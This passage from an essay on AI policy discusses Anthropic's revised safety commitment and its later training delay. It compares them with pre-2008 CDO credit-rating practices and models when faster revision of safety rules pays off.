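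Anthropic then slowed down anyway. On 30 November, Amodei still called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argued for a slower pace (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

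Dropping the commitment did not stop Anthropic from slowing down when it saw a reason to, which supports Karnofsky. But no rule requires the delay, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. A six-week delay probably does not meet that standard. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement.

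Amodei also wants a law that would stop companies from training or deploying models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. His proposal resembles the promise Anthropic dropped, but would apply to every company. It is consistent with the reason Anthropic gave in February and partly answers Williams and Freund, who had said that by its own logic the company should push harder for regulation.

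Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic would not follow. They may be right, but they also fear that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. Anthropic could restore the old wording in a day, but it could not reverse any changes other companies had made, and persuading people to rely on the promise again would take much longer.

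### Credit ratings before 2008

Rating agencies revised private rules under commercial pressure long before AI companies did. Before the financial crisis, banks pooled mortgages and other debts into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in slices. Investors in the top slice were paid first, so that slice could earn an AAA rating even if the debts in the pool were poor. An agency used a model to work out how large the AAA slice could be, but the agency could depart from the model without asking anyone. The bank that issued the CDO chose and paid the agency.

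In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the AAA slices that a leading rating agency approved for 916 CDOs with those its own model implied. In an earlier draft, where they describe the CDOs as issued between 1997 and 2007, they report that the approved slices were 12.1% larger on average.

After analysts' adjustments, the final CDO ratings were less accurate than the model. They should have been more accurate if the analysts were correcting for something the model missed. The CDOs for which the model allowed the smallest AAA slices got the largest adjustments, and the CDOs with larger adjustments later had worse downgrades. The usual reasons for departing from a model did not explain this pattern.

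A model could outperform the ratings and still be bad. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) warns that the simulations behind the ratings were prone to error. It found that 64% of downgrades of structured products in 2007 and 2008 involved home equity loans or first mortgages. CDOs built from these securities accounted for 42% of the write-downs at financial institutions worldwide. The models probably needed to become stricter, but the analysts' adjustments made the ratings more lenient.

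### Does rivalry reward accuracy?

Credit ratings also offer some evidence on what competition does to certifiers. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one agency. If opinion shopping by issuers, the usual worry, were the only problem, the slices with one rating should have been riskier.

The two agencies disagreed considerably about the quality of the debts and how likely they were to default together, yet they typically approved AAA slices of the same size. When one agency's assumptions were more lenient, the other adjusted the size of its AAA slice upward. Investors paid extra for a second rating that was probably not very independent of the first.

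The study covers one product in an unusual boom, and CDOs that attracted two ratings may have differed in other ways. But if the pattern carries over to AI, the rules against opinion shopping that Brundage and colleagues propose would not be enough, because auditors can match a lenient rival even if no client switches. Requiring auditors to publish each departure from their own method, with the reason, would help more. Under regulatory markets, a government would also measure outcomes, but CDO investors could measure defaults too, and the defaults came after they had bought the bonds.

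Amodei argues that rivalry can also raise standards. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which gives his argument some support. But adopting a framework demands little of a company, and Mowshowitz suggests that nobody followed when it came to actually holding back. Rivalry seems to spread practices that recruits and customers can see and that require little sacrifice.

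Certifiers face the same limit when their customers need a certificate only to satisfy the law. An insurer that has to pay when a system fails has a reason to prefer an accurate certifier, so competition among certifiers would probably work better where whoever chooses the certifier also pays for failures.

### What stability is worth

Companies hire staff, sign contracts and design products around the rules, so each revision costs them money even if it improves the rules. When the Omnibus appeared just before the old deadline, the law firm Garrigues wrote in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* that many organisations would have to revisit their compliance plans. Companies that had ignored the deadline saved the money that others had spent early for nothing, so companies may take the next deadline less seriously.

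To include this cost in the formula, let h be the harm from a year under a wrong rule and c the cost of adapting to each new text. The average cost per year is then r(hL + c) / (1 − q + rL), and shortening the lag reduces it only if h(1 − q) is greater than rc. If evidence overturns a rule once a year and every revision succeeds, faster revision helps when a year under a wrong rule does more harm than adapting to a new one. If four revisions in five fail, the harm has to be more than five times the cost of adapting. A body that often gets its revisions wrong should therefore improve its revisions before speeding them up.

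Companies pay to adapt when a rule is revised, while the public often suffers most of the harm from a lax rule. Companies therefore have more reason to ask for stability when a rule is too lax than when it is too strict. Smaller companies have a better case for stability, because they have fewer people to read each new version. Raposo argues that uncertainty favours those with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with it. Frequent revision can create uncertainty, just as complicated rules do.

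Karnofsky thinks it should be hard to change "good policies for bad reasons", but he objects to a general presumption against change. His view is sensible for a test procedure, which is useful only while it measures the right thing. A promise is different, because other people plan around it, and part of its value is that the company will keep it even when that becomes expensive.

Supporters of speed are right that a mistaken rule can do little harm if the rule-maker quickly undoes it, as when companies file a needless report for three months. But if a mistaken rule lets a company drop a safeguard for three months and somebody steals the model in that time, restoring the safeguard does not undo the theft. Strict rules can do lasting harm too, for example by keeping a useful medical tool from patients, but a temporary restriction is usually easier to reverse than the theft of a model. Rule-makers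 should therefore demand stronger evidence before they loosen a safety rule than before they tighten one for a trial period.

Anthropic is now running such a trial. According to Constantin, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. If the 14-day wait turns out to be useless, Anthropic will have lost two weeks of research with each such model.
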